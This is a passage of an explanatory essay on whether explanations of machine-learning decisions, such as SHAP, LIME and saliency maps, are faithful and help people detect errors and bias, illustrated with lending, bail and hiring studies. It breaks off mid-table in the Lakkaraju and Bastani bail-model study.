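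Much of the secrecy around COMPAS is commercial. Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it, but the company might then struggle to charge for it. She therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could ban opaque models wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This rule seems easier to enforce, and it would also produce evidence about how much accuracy is lost by using readable models.

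### How much accuracy readable models give up

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her claim is strongest for tabular data, meaning data like the lender's, with a row for each person and columns that mean something, such as income. She compares COMPAS with a model that consists of three rules:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
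- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of correct and incorrect predictions were similar to those of COMPAS.

An algorithm found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

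share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, and Rudin concedes that building a good interpretable model can take much more effort and expertise than training an opaque one.

Rudin gives a second example from lending. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants were to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the opaque ones.

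Rudin's theoretical argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one. When the data leave a lot of uncertainty, many different models may be about equally accurate. A larger and more varied set is more likely to include a model that people can read. Rudin presents this as a reason to expect readable models in many fields, not as proof that they always exist.

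The argument fits re-arrest and loan default well, because both depend on events that no form records. It applies less well where a complex model can predict almost perfectly and simple ones cannot. Rudin's examples are several years old and come partly from her own projects. More recently, Cinà and colleagues agreed that simple models can match complex ones if developers prepare the inputs well, and cited a readable stroke-prediction model that did. But they acknowledged that simpler models sometimes perform worse. It therefore seems reasonable to try a readable model first on tabular data, but not to assume it will always be as accurate as a complex one.

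Readable models are harder to build for images. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of their training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones her colleagues built them from. They are only partly readable, though. A user can see which parts the network matched, but another deep network still computes the similarities, so the user may not know why two patches count as alike.

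Rudin offers no comparable example for language. The models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights, and nobody has built a readable model that writes as well. Her advice therefore helps people who want to use a chatbot only by suggesting that they use something else for high-stakes decisions.

### Whether people catch a readable model's mistakes

Even a perfectly readable model may not help its users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The simplest version of the model was

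price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Participants saw a model with either two or eight inputs. Some could see its weights, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone got the same apartment details and predicted prices, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

Most of the apartments were ordinary, but a few had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model overpriced these because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It valued a one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment at $1.19 million when the real price was about $650,000. The researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model valued at about $1.5 million.

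In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than did people who saw the eight-input model without its weights. Participants would have done better on average by accepting the predictions. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't.

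| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Worse with visible weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse with visible weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse with visible weights, but no significant difference with the warning |

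Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. This would explain why the disadvantage disappeared when a warning pointed out that number. It might also explain the result of the third experiment, in which people had already looked at each apartment and priced it themselves. The researchers suggest asking users for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's workings until someone asks to see them.

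These results come from members of the public doing one task with a few unusual apartments, so doctors or loan officers might do better with models in their own field. But the weights were completely faithful to the model and simple enough to use, and they still didn't help people catch a large mistake. This is a reason not to expect much from post hoc explanations either, since they are usually less faithful.

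These results don't show that readable models are useless. The researchers designed the strange apartments by reading the formula, which made it obvious that extra bathrooms would inflate the price. They had time to study the model and were looking for its weaknesses, while the participants were estimating the price of one apartment after another.

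## Transparency and whether explanations report what the model does

The two bars on the loan officer's screen show that the lender's software uses income and missed payments, but little else that ISO/IEC includes under transparency. The officer can't see how often the software refuses people who would have repaid, whether its developers trained it on loans from before a recession, or whether a "default" in their records meant one late payment or six. These facts are the same for every applicant, so she wouldn't learn them by reading more charts.

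Providers sometimes have good reasons to withhold such facts. ISO/IEC notes that disclosing some of them can violate security, privacy or confidentiality. The bank could still show them to an auditor or publish a summary, but it can't make up for withholding them by explaining more outputs.

An explanation might make the software transparent in a narrower sense, by accurately reporting how the software reached one decision. Explanations may not do even this, partly because of what counts as an explanation.

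### Reasons that counted and reasons that would have been enough

Under ISO/IEC's definition, an explanation can be either a rationale, which gives the factors that actually affected the decision, or a justification, which gives factors that were sufficient for the decision but may not have affected it. The definition doesn't require providers to say which one they are giving.

Suppose one lender's software refuses an applicant because of three missed payments, and another's refuses him because of his postcode, but both display "three missed payments" as the reason. The loan officers see the same explanation, but it is accurate only at the first lender. They could test the explanation by resubmitting the application with no missed payments, which the first lender's software would approve and the second's would still refuse. However, they may not have the time or permission to do this.

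A justification is sometimes all a user needs. If the officer only wants to know whether the bank's policy supports this refusal, three missed payments may be enough. But ISO/IEC also wants explanations to help people ensure "that a decision was taken for the right reasons", and she needs a rationale for that. She also needs one to predict other decisions, because the second lender's software will refuse the next applicant from that postcode even if he has never missed a payment.

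It isn't enough to check that an explanation predicts what the system does, which ISO/IEC calls behavioural accuracy. If most people in the postcode have missed payments, "missed payments" will predict most of the second lender's refusals. Rudin's re-arrest example has the same problem, since an imitation that used race could match the predictions of a model that didn't.

Sometimes a decision has no single main reason. For example, lending software might refuse anyone with three missed payments and also anyone from a certain postcode. An applicant who meets both conditions would still be refused if only one of them changed, because either is enough for a refusal. An accurate explanation would give both reasons, but a method that has to pick one will leave the loan officer with a false picture of how the software works.

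### Two correct explanations of one decision

Explanations can also conflict when every one of them comes from a correct calculation on the real model. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) only if an applicant has both a job and a clean record, and otherwise outputs 0. One applicant has both, so his inputs are (1, 1) and the model approves him. The Shapley calculation behind SHAP, which averages over the orders in which one could add the inputs, gives different answers for different baselines:

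| Baseline | Job | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| No job, no clean record (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Job, no clean record (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

In the first baseline, both the job and the clean record are missing. Adding one of them leaves the output at 0, and adding the other then raises it to 1. Each input comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 0.5 of the credit. In the second baseline, the job is already present, so the clean record gets all the credit.

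Both rows are correct answers to different questions. The second would suit an officer who wonders why the lender approved this man and not his neighbour, who has a job but a bad record. The model would have refused the man without his job, but if the officer doesn't know that the row compares him with his neighbour, she may take the 0 to mean that the job played no part.

Methods can also disagree because they measure different kinds of effect. If a system assigns a 99.9% probability that a photograph shows a melanoma, making the lesion slightly darker can hardly raise that figure. A saliency map based on small changes will therefore be nearly blank, even over the pixels that led to the classification. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this problem, known as saturation. Another method, Integrated Gradients, avoids it by starting from a baseline such as a black image,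 changing it in small steps into the real photograph, and adding up the effects of those steps. A dermatologist who compared the two maps would see a conflict, although neither map contains a mistake.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most or in which direction an input pushed the output, but didn't much mind if the numbers differed, since different methods use different scales. One data scientist had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, and another in which the same bankruptcy counted against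 refusal.

The researchers then measured disagreement between six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. For one test, they trained a neural network on seven inputs to predict the risk scores of COMPAS, an American tool that predicts re-arrest. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders for some defendants.

The methods disagreed more on text. When the network sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position. On images, agreement depended on how finely the methods divided the picture. LIME and SHAP ranked whole regions in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two methods that scored individual pixels showed almost no agreement (0.001).

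Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that included it. Roughly a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition.

The researchers also asked people how they handled disagreements between explanations at work, and 14 answered. Seven had personal rules, five had no way to decide, and two would have tried to measure which explanation was more accurate. The paper reports that 86% used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know what to do, but a percentage based on so few people is weak evidence.

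Choosing the explanation that fits one's intuition is a particularly bad way to judge a system. An explanation that exposes a flaw will often look strange, so people who discard strange explanations will tend to keep the favorable ones. The loan officer is in a worse position than the data scientists because she sees only one explanation, and the provider, which would rather its product looked good, has already chosen the method and the baseline.

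This research is several years old, but newer work has not solved the problem. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), earlier studies established that explanation methods disagree with each other, that LIME's results depend on which altered copies of an input it happens to generate, and that SHAP's results depend on how developers represent the inputs. For example, recording income as a band instead of an exact figure might change its apparent importance.

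Explanations can also change when a developer retrains a model on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are closely correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their lending example, the model uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, which carry much of the same information. If the model is retrained 20 times with different random starting points, income can rank first about half the time and the ratio the other half.

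Each of those rankings may accurately describe its own model, so their differences are not evidence that the method misreports anything. But because they differ, an officer shouldn't read "income matters most" as a fact about lending, or expect it to hold after the next update. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average is more stable, but it doesn't explain the model that refused the applicant unless the bank also makes its decisions by averaging those models.

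*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. If this training makes the model simpler around each case, the explanations themselves may improve. Otherwise, agreement between methods could become weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate, because the model was trained to produce it.

### Saliency maps that hardly depend on the model

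Disagreement between explanations shows that users need to know more about them, but not which ones are wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that catches some of the wrong ones. If a map reflects what a trained network does, destroying what the network has learned should change the map.

The researchers broke networks in two ways. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output layer until nothing it had learned was left. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network on the result. That network could memorise its training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones.

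| Method | What happened to its maps |
|---|---|
| Gradient (the early method of Simonyan and colleagues) | Changed substantially |
| GradCAM | Changed substantially |
| Integrated Gradients; gradient multiplied by input | Signs changed, but the object's outline stayed visible |
| Guided Backpropagation; Guided GradCAM | Did not change when the weights were randomised |

Guided Backpropagation produces crisp, convincing pictures, but they look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network. A lesion has a visible edge, so a map that mostly traces edges will highlight it whether or not the system has learned anything about cancer. A dermatologist who checks whether the bright pixels fall on the lesion would see that they do and conclude that the system was using the right part of the image.

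The methods in the third row have a different problem. Someone who glanced at the overall shape might not notice that the network was broken, though a close look at which pixels counted for and against the output could reveal it. Adebayo and colleagues warn against relying on visual inspection alone.

Researchers still use these tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied the weight test to a new kind of image model in 2025, and the model's maps changed a great deal, as they should. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that passing is only a minimum requirement. A program that turned a network's weights into meaningless coloured dots would pass the weight test, because changing the weights would change the dots.

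### What an attribution leaves open

A more general criticism concerns what users can infer from an attribution even when the software has calculated it correctly. Suppose a model scores loan applications partly on the amount requested. Half of past applicants asked for £5,000 and half for £25,000, and the current applicant wants £15,000. Here are two models that the lender might be using:

| Amount requested | Points from model A | Points from model B |
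|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 0 | 8 |
| £14,000 | 5 | 7 |
| £15,000 (this applicant) | 6 | 6 |
| £16,000 | 7 | 5 |
| £25,000 | 8 | 0 |

In both models, past applicants average 4 points for the amount requested and this applicant gets 6, so SHAP gives that feature an attribution of +2. Under model A he would score higher by asking for slightly more, and under model B by asking for slightly less. Nobody could tell from the +2 which model the lender uses.

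*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Second, if the model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's attribution must depend only on that input's effect.

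The theorem also relies on two assumptions. First, the input can vary smoothly around the case in question, and the baseline includes values further away. Second, the model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave one way near the case and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy the second assumption, but a plain weighted sum does not.

Under these conditions, no rule for reading an attribution can guarantee better results than guessing on yes-or-no questions about how the output responds to an input near the case. For any such question, such as whether raising the input raises the output, and any attribution, the family contains one model with that attribution for which the answer is "yes" and another for which it is "no". In medical-testing terms, the rule's worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 100%, which tossing a coin also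 achieves.

A guarantee has to cover the worst case, but attributions might be more reliable on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution would have predicted the effect on the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

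SHAP correctly divides the gap between one output and the average output among the inputs. Its defenders usually say it was never meant to predict what happens when an input changes, but people still use it for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. In the earlier example, the applicant's job also had a value of 0, yet the applicant could not have got the loan without it.

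Other researchers blame the practice of scoring each input separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that single-input attributions can fail even on very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and proposes attributing the output to groups of inputs instead. For the lender who requires both a job and a clean record, one score for the pair would be more accurate than a separate score for each. Someone still has to find the right groups, and an explanation with many overlapping groups would be hard to read.

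*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to counterfactuals. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some ways the model might treat other cases, beyond those the output alone rules out. If the model could be arbitrarily complicated, gradients, SHAP values and counterfactuals are all uninformative in this sense, and collecting any finite number of them doesn't help.

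For example, the applicant may learn truthfully that he would have got the loan with two missed payments instead of three. He would assume that one missed payment would be even better. He would be right under the lender's simple formula, but a sufficiently erratic model might reject him with one missed payment.

The same explanations become informative once the user knows that the model is simple or stable enough, for instance that its score can't jump when an input changes slightly. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplying such facts along with the explanation. This seems sensible, but the approach also seems limited. Their results on tabular data fit their conjecture that local explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple, and people need post hoc explanations least for simple models.

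### Whether faithfulness can be measured

Supporters of explanations can accept most of these results and argue that researchers need better methods. If researchers can measure how faithful an explanation is to the model, they can discard the bad methods and improve the good ones, just as they use accuracy to choose and improve models.

Faithfulness has to be measured, because users can't judge it by eye. If a heat map misses the lesion in a photograph, either the system used the wrong part of the image or it used the right part and the map is wrong. A map that covers the lesion is also ambiguous, because the system and the map may both be right or both be wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues warn in *Unifying VXAI* (2025) that people who judge explanations by appearance may lose trust in a good model or, worse, gain trust in a flawed one.

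Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduced or used automatic ways to evaluate explanations. They sorted the measures into 41 groups, some for faithfulness and others for qualities such as brevity, and found no agreed standard. Evaluation is difficult mainly because nobody has the correct explanation of a real opaque model to compare with. For this reason, *XAI-Units* (2025) describes the usual scores as only a rough indication of how methods compare. It proposes unit tests, in which researchers test methods on models built to behave in a known way. These can expose a bad method, but a method that succeeds on small artificial models may still fail on a large real one.

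Most measures change the inputs and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 95% chance of default because of his missed payments, his low income and the large loan he wants. One explanation names missed payments as the main reason, and another names low income. To compare them, an engineer hides some of the inputs:

| What the model can see | Chance of default |
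|---|---|
| All three inputs | 95% |
| Missed payments only | 60% |
| Low income only | 20% |
| Everything except missed payments | 90% |
| Everything except low income | 60% |

Sufficiency measures how much of the prediction remains when the model is given only the named reason. Missed payments score better, because they keep the prediction at 60%, compared with 20% for low income. Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction falls when the named reason is hidden and the model is given everything else. Low income scores better on this measure, because hiding it lowers the prediction by 35 points, compared with 5 for missed payments. In this model, low income matters mainly in combination with a large loan. The two measures therefore favour different explanations for the same model and applicant.

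In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error when the explanation is used to predict how the score will change when the inputs change.

The result depends on which changes the engineer tries. Take the lender's formula with its extra 4-point penalty for people who earn under £35,000 and have missed more than two payments. An explanation tells the officer that each missed payment costs this applicant 3 points:

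| Change to the application | Predicted effect | Actual effect | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more missed payment | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| One fewer missed payment | +3 | +7 | 16 |

An engineer who tests only the first change will find no error in the explanation, while one who tests both changes equally often will find an average error of 8. If the officer wants to know what would have got the applicant his loan, the second row matters, and the explanation is badly wrong there.

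Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a general requirement of faithfulness leaves open what an explanation claims, which comparisons would test that claim, and how to combine the results. They argue that these decisions should depend on what people will use the explanation for. They apply this to the notices in which American lenders must give their principal reasons for refusing credit. They examine one bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons, and find that the purpose of the notices supports some of the bank's choices but doesn't settle others.

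This is a good answer to the view that faithfulness is meaningless because its measures conflict. It also means a provider can't usefully advertise its explanations as "95% faithful" without describing the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

Hiding an input to test whether it matters can also give ambiguous results. If an engineer greys out a lesion in a photo, the model's output may change because the lesion mattered or because the training images contained no grey squares on skin. Some researchers avoid this by removing the inputs from all the training data and training the model again, but the results then describe the retrained model rather than the one the user wanted to know about.

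### Agreement as a substitute for the right answer

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes checking explanations for consistency when there is no correct explanation to compare them with. It requires each method to give similar explanations for similar cases or models and different explanations for different ones, and it requires several methods that pursue the same goal to agree with each other. The idea is familiar from experimental science, where a result is more believable if instruments with different weaknesses all produce it.

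A saliency method whose maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised fails the first of these requirements, because it gives similar explanations for two very different models. The methods that Krishna and colleagues compared often fail the second, because they disagree with one another. The two Shapley calculations for the man with a job and a clean record also disagree, but it would be unfair to count this as a failure, because they use different baselines and so answer different questions.

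Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be wrong, and their argument is conceptual, with no new experiments. Agreement between explanation methods is better evidence that they are right when the methods make different kinds of mistakes. LIME and SHAP both work by running the model on altered cases, many of which are unlike anything in real life. If the model behaves strangely on such cases, both methods may be wrong in the same way. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated instruments.

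Consistency checks also depend on nobody trying to defeat them. Günther and colleagues note that a dishonest provider can design explanations to look innocent, which is hard for outsiders to detect afterwards.

### Testing one claim at a time

Narrow, definite claims are easier to check than whole explanations. The bank can test the counterfactual about missed payments with one altered application. It can test "his postcode made no difference" by changing only the postcode, although it would have to try many postcodes to be sure.

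Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much the same approach: deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running it on enough altered cases to find out. They calculate how many runs it would take to check whether a 5% change in ten inputs, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears on an X-ray, can shift the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how sharply the model's output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. The number of runs grows very quickly with the number of inputs considered together, so this approach can test a specific suspicion but can't give a complete account of a large model.

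Such tests suit a developer or an auditor better than a loan officer, who usually can't run the software thousands of times, or perhaps even twice. She could still benefit if the bank told her what the two bars measure, what baseline they use, and how often changing the inputs had the predicted effect. She might learn, for example, that the chart compares this applicant with the average one, and that she shouldn't use it to advise him on what to change. But she would have to trust the bank's tests and whoever ran them.

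## Fairness and whether users can see bias in an explanation

Even if the bank's tests show that the two bars on the loan officer's screen are accurate, she may want to know whether the software is fair. If one of the bars were labeled "sex", she would see that the software uses something it probably shouldn't. But lenders usually keep such inputs out of their software, and a system can be biased without them.

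### Three meanings of fairness

A lender's software meets a standard of group fairness if some statistic about its results, such as the share of applicants it approves, is about the same for each group. Procedural fairness concerns how the software reaches its decisions, including whether it uses legitimate information and applies the same standards to everyone. Perceived fairness is how fair people think the results or the procedure are, and they can be wrong. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people tended to regard decisions against them as unfair whatever explanation they got.

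Group fairness is the hardest of these to judge from an explanation. Imagine that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Number of these the software refuses | 8 | 15 |
| Share of these the software refuses | 10% | 30% |

The software is three times as likely to refuse a creditworthy applicant from group B as one from group A. Yet the explanation of every refusal cites only income and debt, and all of the explanations may be accurate. To notice the gap, the officer would have to know each applicant's group and which refused applicants would have repaid. Collecting all 23 explanations wouldn't help, because they give the same two reasons in both groups.

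Such a gap can arise without anyone intending it. If the software counts student loans like any other debt, and people in group B have more student loans but repay as reliably as other people on the same income, it would underestimate how likely many of them are to repay. Debt is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, so the officer would see nothing odd in the explanation.

Even someone with these figures would need to decide which statistic matters. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group, and the software fails this test. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in each group, counting all applicants whether or not they would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 80 people in group A and 50 in group B, which satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial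 Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites proofs that several standard criteria cannot all hold at once when the groups have different repayment rates.

### Why leaving out a protected attribute is not enough

Many people would call the lender's software fair because it doesn't use group membership, an idea researchers call fairness through unawareness. The idea is attractive partly because it seems easy to check, since the officer only has to look for group membership among the reasons in an explanation.

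Leaving out a protected attribute is not enough to ensure group fairness, as the table shows. Other inputs can also carry the same information. For example, a postcode may indicate ethnicity. Deck and colleagues add that LIME and SHAP, the two most popular attribution methods, don't account for such correlations, so a bar for postcode doesn't show that postcode partly stands for ethnicity.

A model also doesn't have to ignore group membership to be fair. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests used to predict success at college, which some students can afford to retake. Suppose students in group A sit the test three times and submit their best score, while students in group B sit it once. A score of 65 in group B might then indicate as much ability as 70 in group A. A single cut-off of 70 would turn away able students from group B, whereas a model that used each student's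 group as an input could adjust for the difference. But an explanation of the second model's decisions would show that it used group membership, and most users would take that as proof of discrimination. Using group membership may also count as discrimination under the law, so a college or lender is not always free to make this correction.

If the explanation shows a bar for sex, the officer can conclude that the software uses sex, which is often unlawful and always worth asking about, but she can conclude very little from the absence of such a bar.

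### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Many researchers have been more hopeful. Deck and colleagues analysed 175 articles, published from 2016 onwards, that make some claim about how explanations contribute to fairness. They sorted the claims into seven types and raised objections to each:

| Claim about explanations | Main caveat |
|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness in general | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and a system can be easy to understand but still unfair |
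| They let people report whether a model meets a formal standard of fairness | A low score for a protected attribute doesn't mean that groups get similar results |
| They let people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about which differences between groups are acceptable |
| They let people reduce unfairness | Removing the influence of a protected attribute can make things worse if the other inputs predict outcomes differently in each group |
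| They help people judge whether a system is fair | Whoever supplies the explanation can mislead them |
| They make people see a system as fairer | People may come to see an unfair system as fair |
| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common explanations don't give them the information they need |

The first claim is the weakest. One widely cited article described explainability as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness" in machine learning models, which is false of the lender's software. The second claim is partly right, because a faithful explanation can show that a model uses a protected attribute directly. But that does not establish whether the model is fair across groups.

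An explanation can mislead users even if the provider doesn't lie. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that providers have an incentive to choose whichever explanation is least likely to expose an unfair decision, because that explanation draws the fewest complaints. They also cite a proof that someone who gets a single explanation from a remote system cannot tell whether it is truthful.

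The survey shows what researchers claim, but doesn't measure how often the claims are true. Testing the claims about users requires experiments that record people's decisions as well as their opinions.

### The same advice with different explanations

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 600 people online and had each of them read 14 short biographies. For each one, participants had to decide whether the person was a professor or a teacher, and they earned a small bonus for every right answer. Recruiters who search for candidates online face similar tasks. An AI recommended an answer each time, and all six of its mistakes followed the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women:

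| Person in the biography | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Woman teacher | 3 | 0 |
| Woman professor | 1 | 3 |
| Man teacher | 1 | 3 |
| Man professor | 3 | 0 |

Someone who always followed the AI would therefore get 8 of the 14 right (57%). They would label three of the four female professors as teachers, but none of the male professors.

A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. For the rest, LIME also highlighted the words in the text that had most influenced the AI. Half of this group saw highlights from a model that could use only task-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other half saw highlights from a model that could use only words that predict gender. These included "husband" and the pronouns, but also less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so all participants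 got the same recommendations and only the highlights differed.

| | No explanation | Task-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of participants' decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| How fair the AI seemed (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men professors wrongly labelled as teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |
| Gap between men and women teachers wrongly labelled as professors | 19.0 points | Wider | Narrower |

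The highlights had a large effect on how fair the AI seemed. Participants who gave it the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI if they saw gendered words highlighted than if they saw task-related ones, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga.

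But the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People who saw gendered words overrode more recommendations, but the ratio of wrong to right ones they overrode was about the same as for people who saw no explanation. They became more suspicious of the AI but no better at spotting its errors.

The gaps between men and women narrowed anyway, through what Schoeffer and colleagues describe as a shift in the types of errors people make. The AI labeled six women as teachers, but three of them were professors. A participant who suspects sexism and relabels two of the six at random can expect to correct one mistake and make a new one. Her accuracy stays the same, but the share of women professors she labels as teachers falls from three in four to two in four, and she now labels one of the three women teachers as a professor.

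Whether the shift counts as an improvement depends on the purpose. A university that wants to advertise jobs to women professors, for example, would miss fewer of them. Participants who saw task-related words produced wider gaps than those who saw no explanation, even though they rated the AI as reasonably fair. The recommendations were equally stereotyped in every condition, so a provider could have made the same advice look fairer while making its results less fair, only by changing which words it highlighted.

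The participants were not recruiters, and the researchers deliberately chose biographies that were hard to classify. It was also reasonable to distrust the model that used gendered words, because it scored 0.77 on a standard measure of accuracy across the full set of test biographies, compared with 0.87 for the other model. The experiment removed this difference by showing only biographies that both models classified the same way. Real explanations may also mix both kinds of word, whereas each participant saw only one kind.

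### Bias that works through a proxy

The gendered words in that experiment were mostly easy to recognise. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) studied less obvious bias in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. With advice from a model, their 350 participants predicted whether applicants would repay small loans on time. US law forbids lenders to consider gender, so the loan records didn't include it. The researchers assigned genders to the applicants so that women repaid late more often, then trained biased models on this data.

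Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so the model could penalise women without using gender. In every set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. The women's approval rate was therefore two-thirds of the men's, and under a common American rule of thumb, anything below four-fifths is evidence of discrimination.

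After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had broken this rule. Some of the people who saw universities also got a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

| What the researchers added | Did people notice the unfairness more? | Women's approval rate relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, when the model used gender | Yes | Fell |
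| Explanations, when the model used university | No | Fell |
| Facts about the bias and the universities, without explanations | Yes | No significant change |
| Facts about the bias and the universities, for people who already had explanations | Yes | Rose |

The first row is the most surprising. People who saw a bar for gender were more likely to call the model unfair, but they approved fewer women than people who saw no bars. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a biased prediction, and some participants' written comments support this. Without explanations, people judged universities by their own impressions, and one participant had never heard of Kenyon College. With explanations, some wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", which is what the bar seemed to imply.

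Telling people about the proxy helped those who had explanations, as did a more general warning that a model can discriminate through inputs such as postcodes. But this mostly offset the harm the explanations had done. People given both explanations and this information recognised the bias better than people given neither, but their decisions were not significantly fairer. Some were not persuaded, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

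These results depend on measuring fairness by demographic parity. In the researchers' data, women repaid late more often, so someone who cares only about accurate predictions might defend approving fewer women. This is also why explanations could raise participants' measured accuracy while making their decisions less equal. But the researchers had invented the link between gender and repayment to imitate historical bias, and most participants presumably didn't want to reproduce that bias.

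### What makes people trust a bail model

If people judge fairness by looking for forbidden inputs, they should trust a model whose explanation leaves those inputs out. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with 41 law students who knew something about bail. They used a model that predicts whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime if released before trial. The model used race and gender, but not whether the defendant had previously been in jail or missed court dates. In an earlier survey, the students had considered race and gender the least acceptable inputs and the other two the most relevant.

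Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three summaries of them, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. All three summaries matched more than 97% of the model's predictions.

| What the student saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| A summary that mentioned race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
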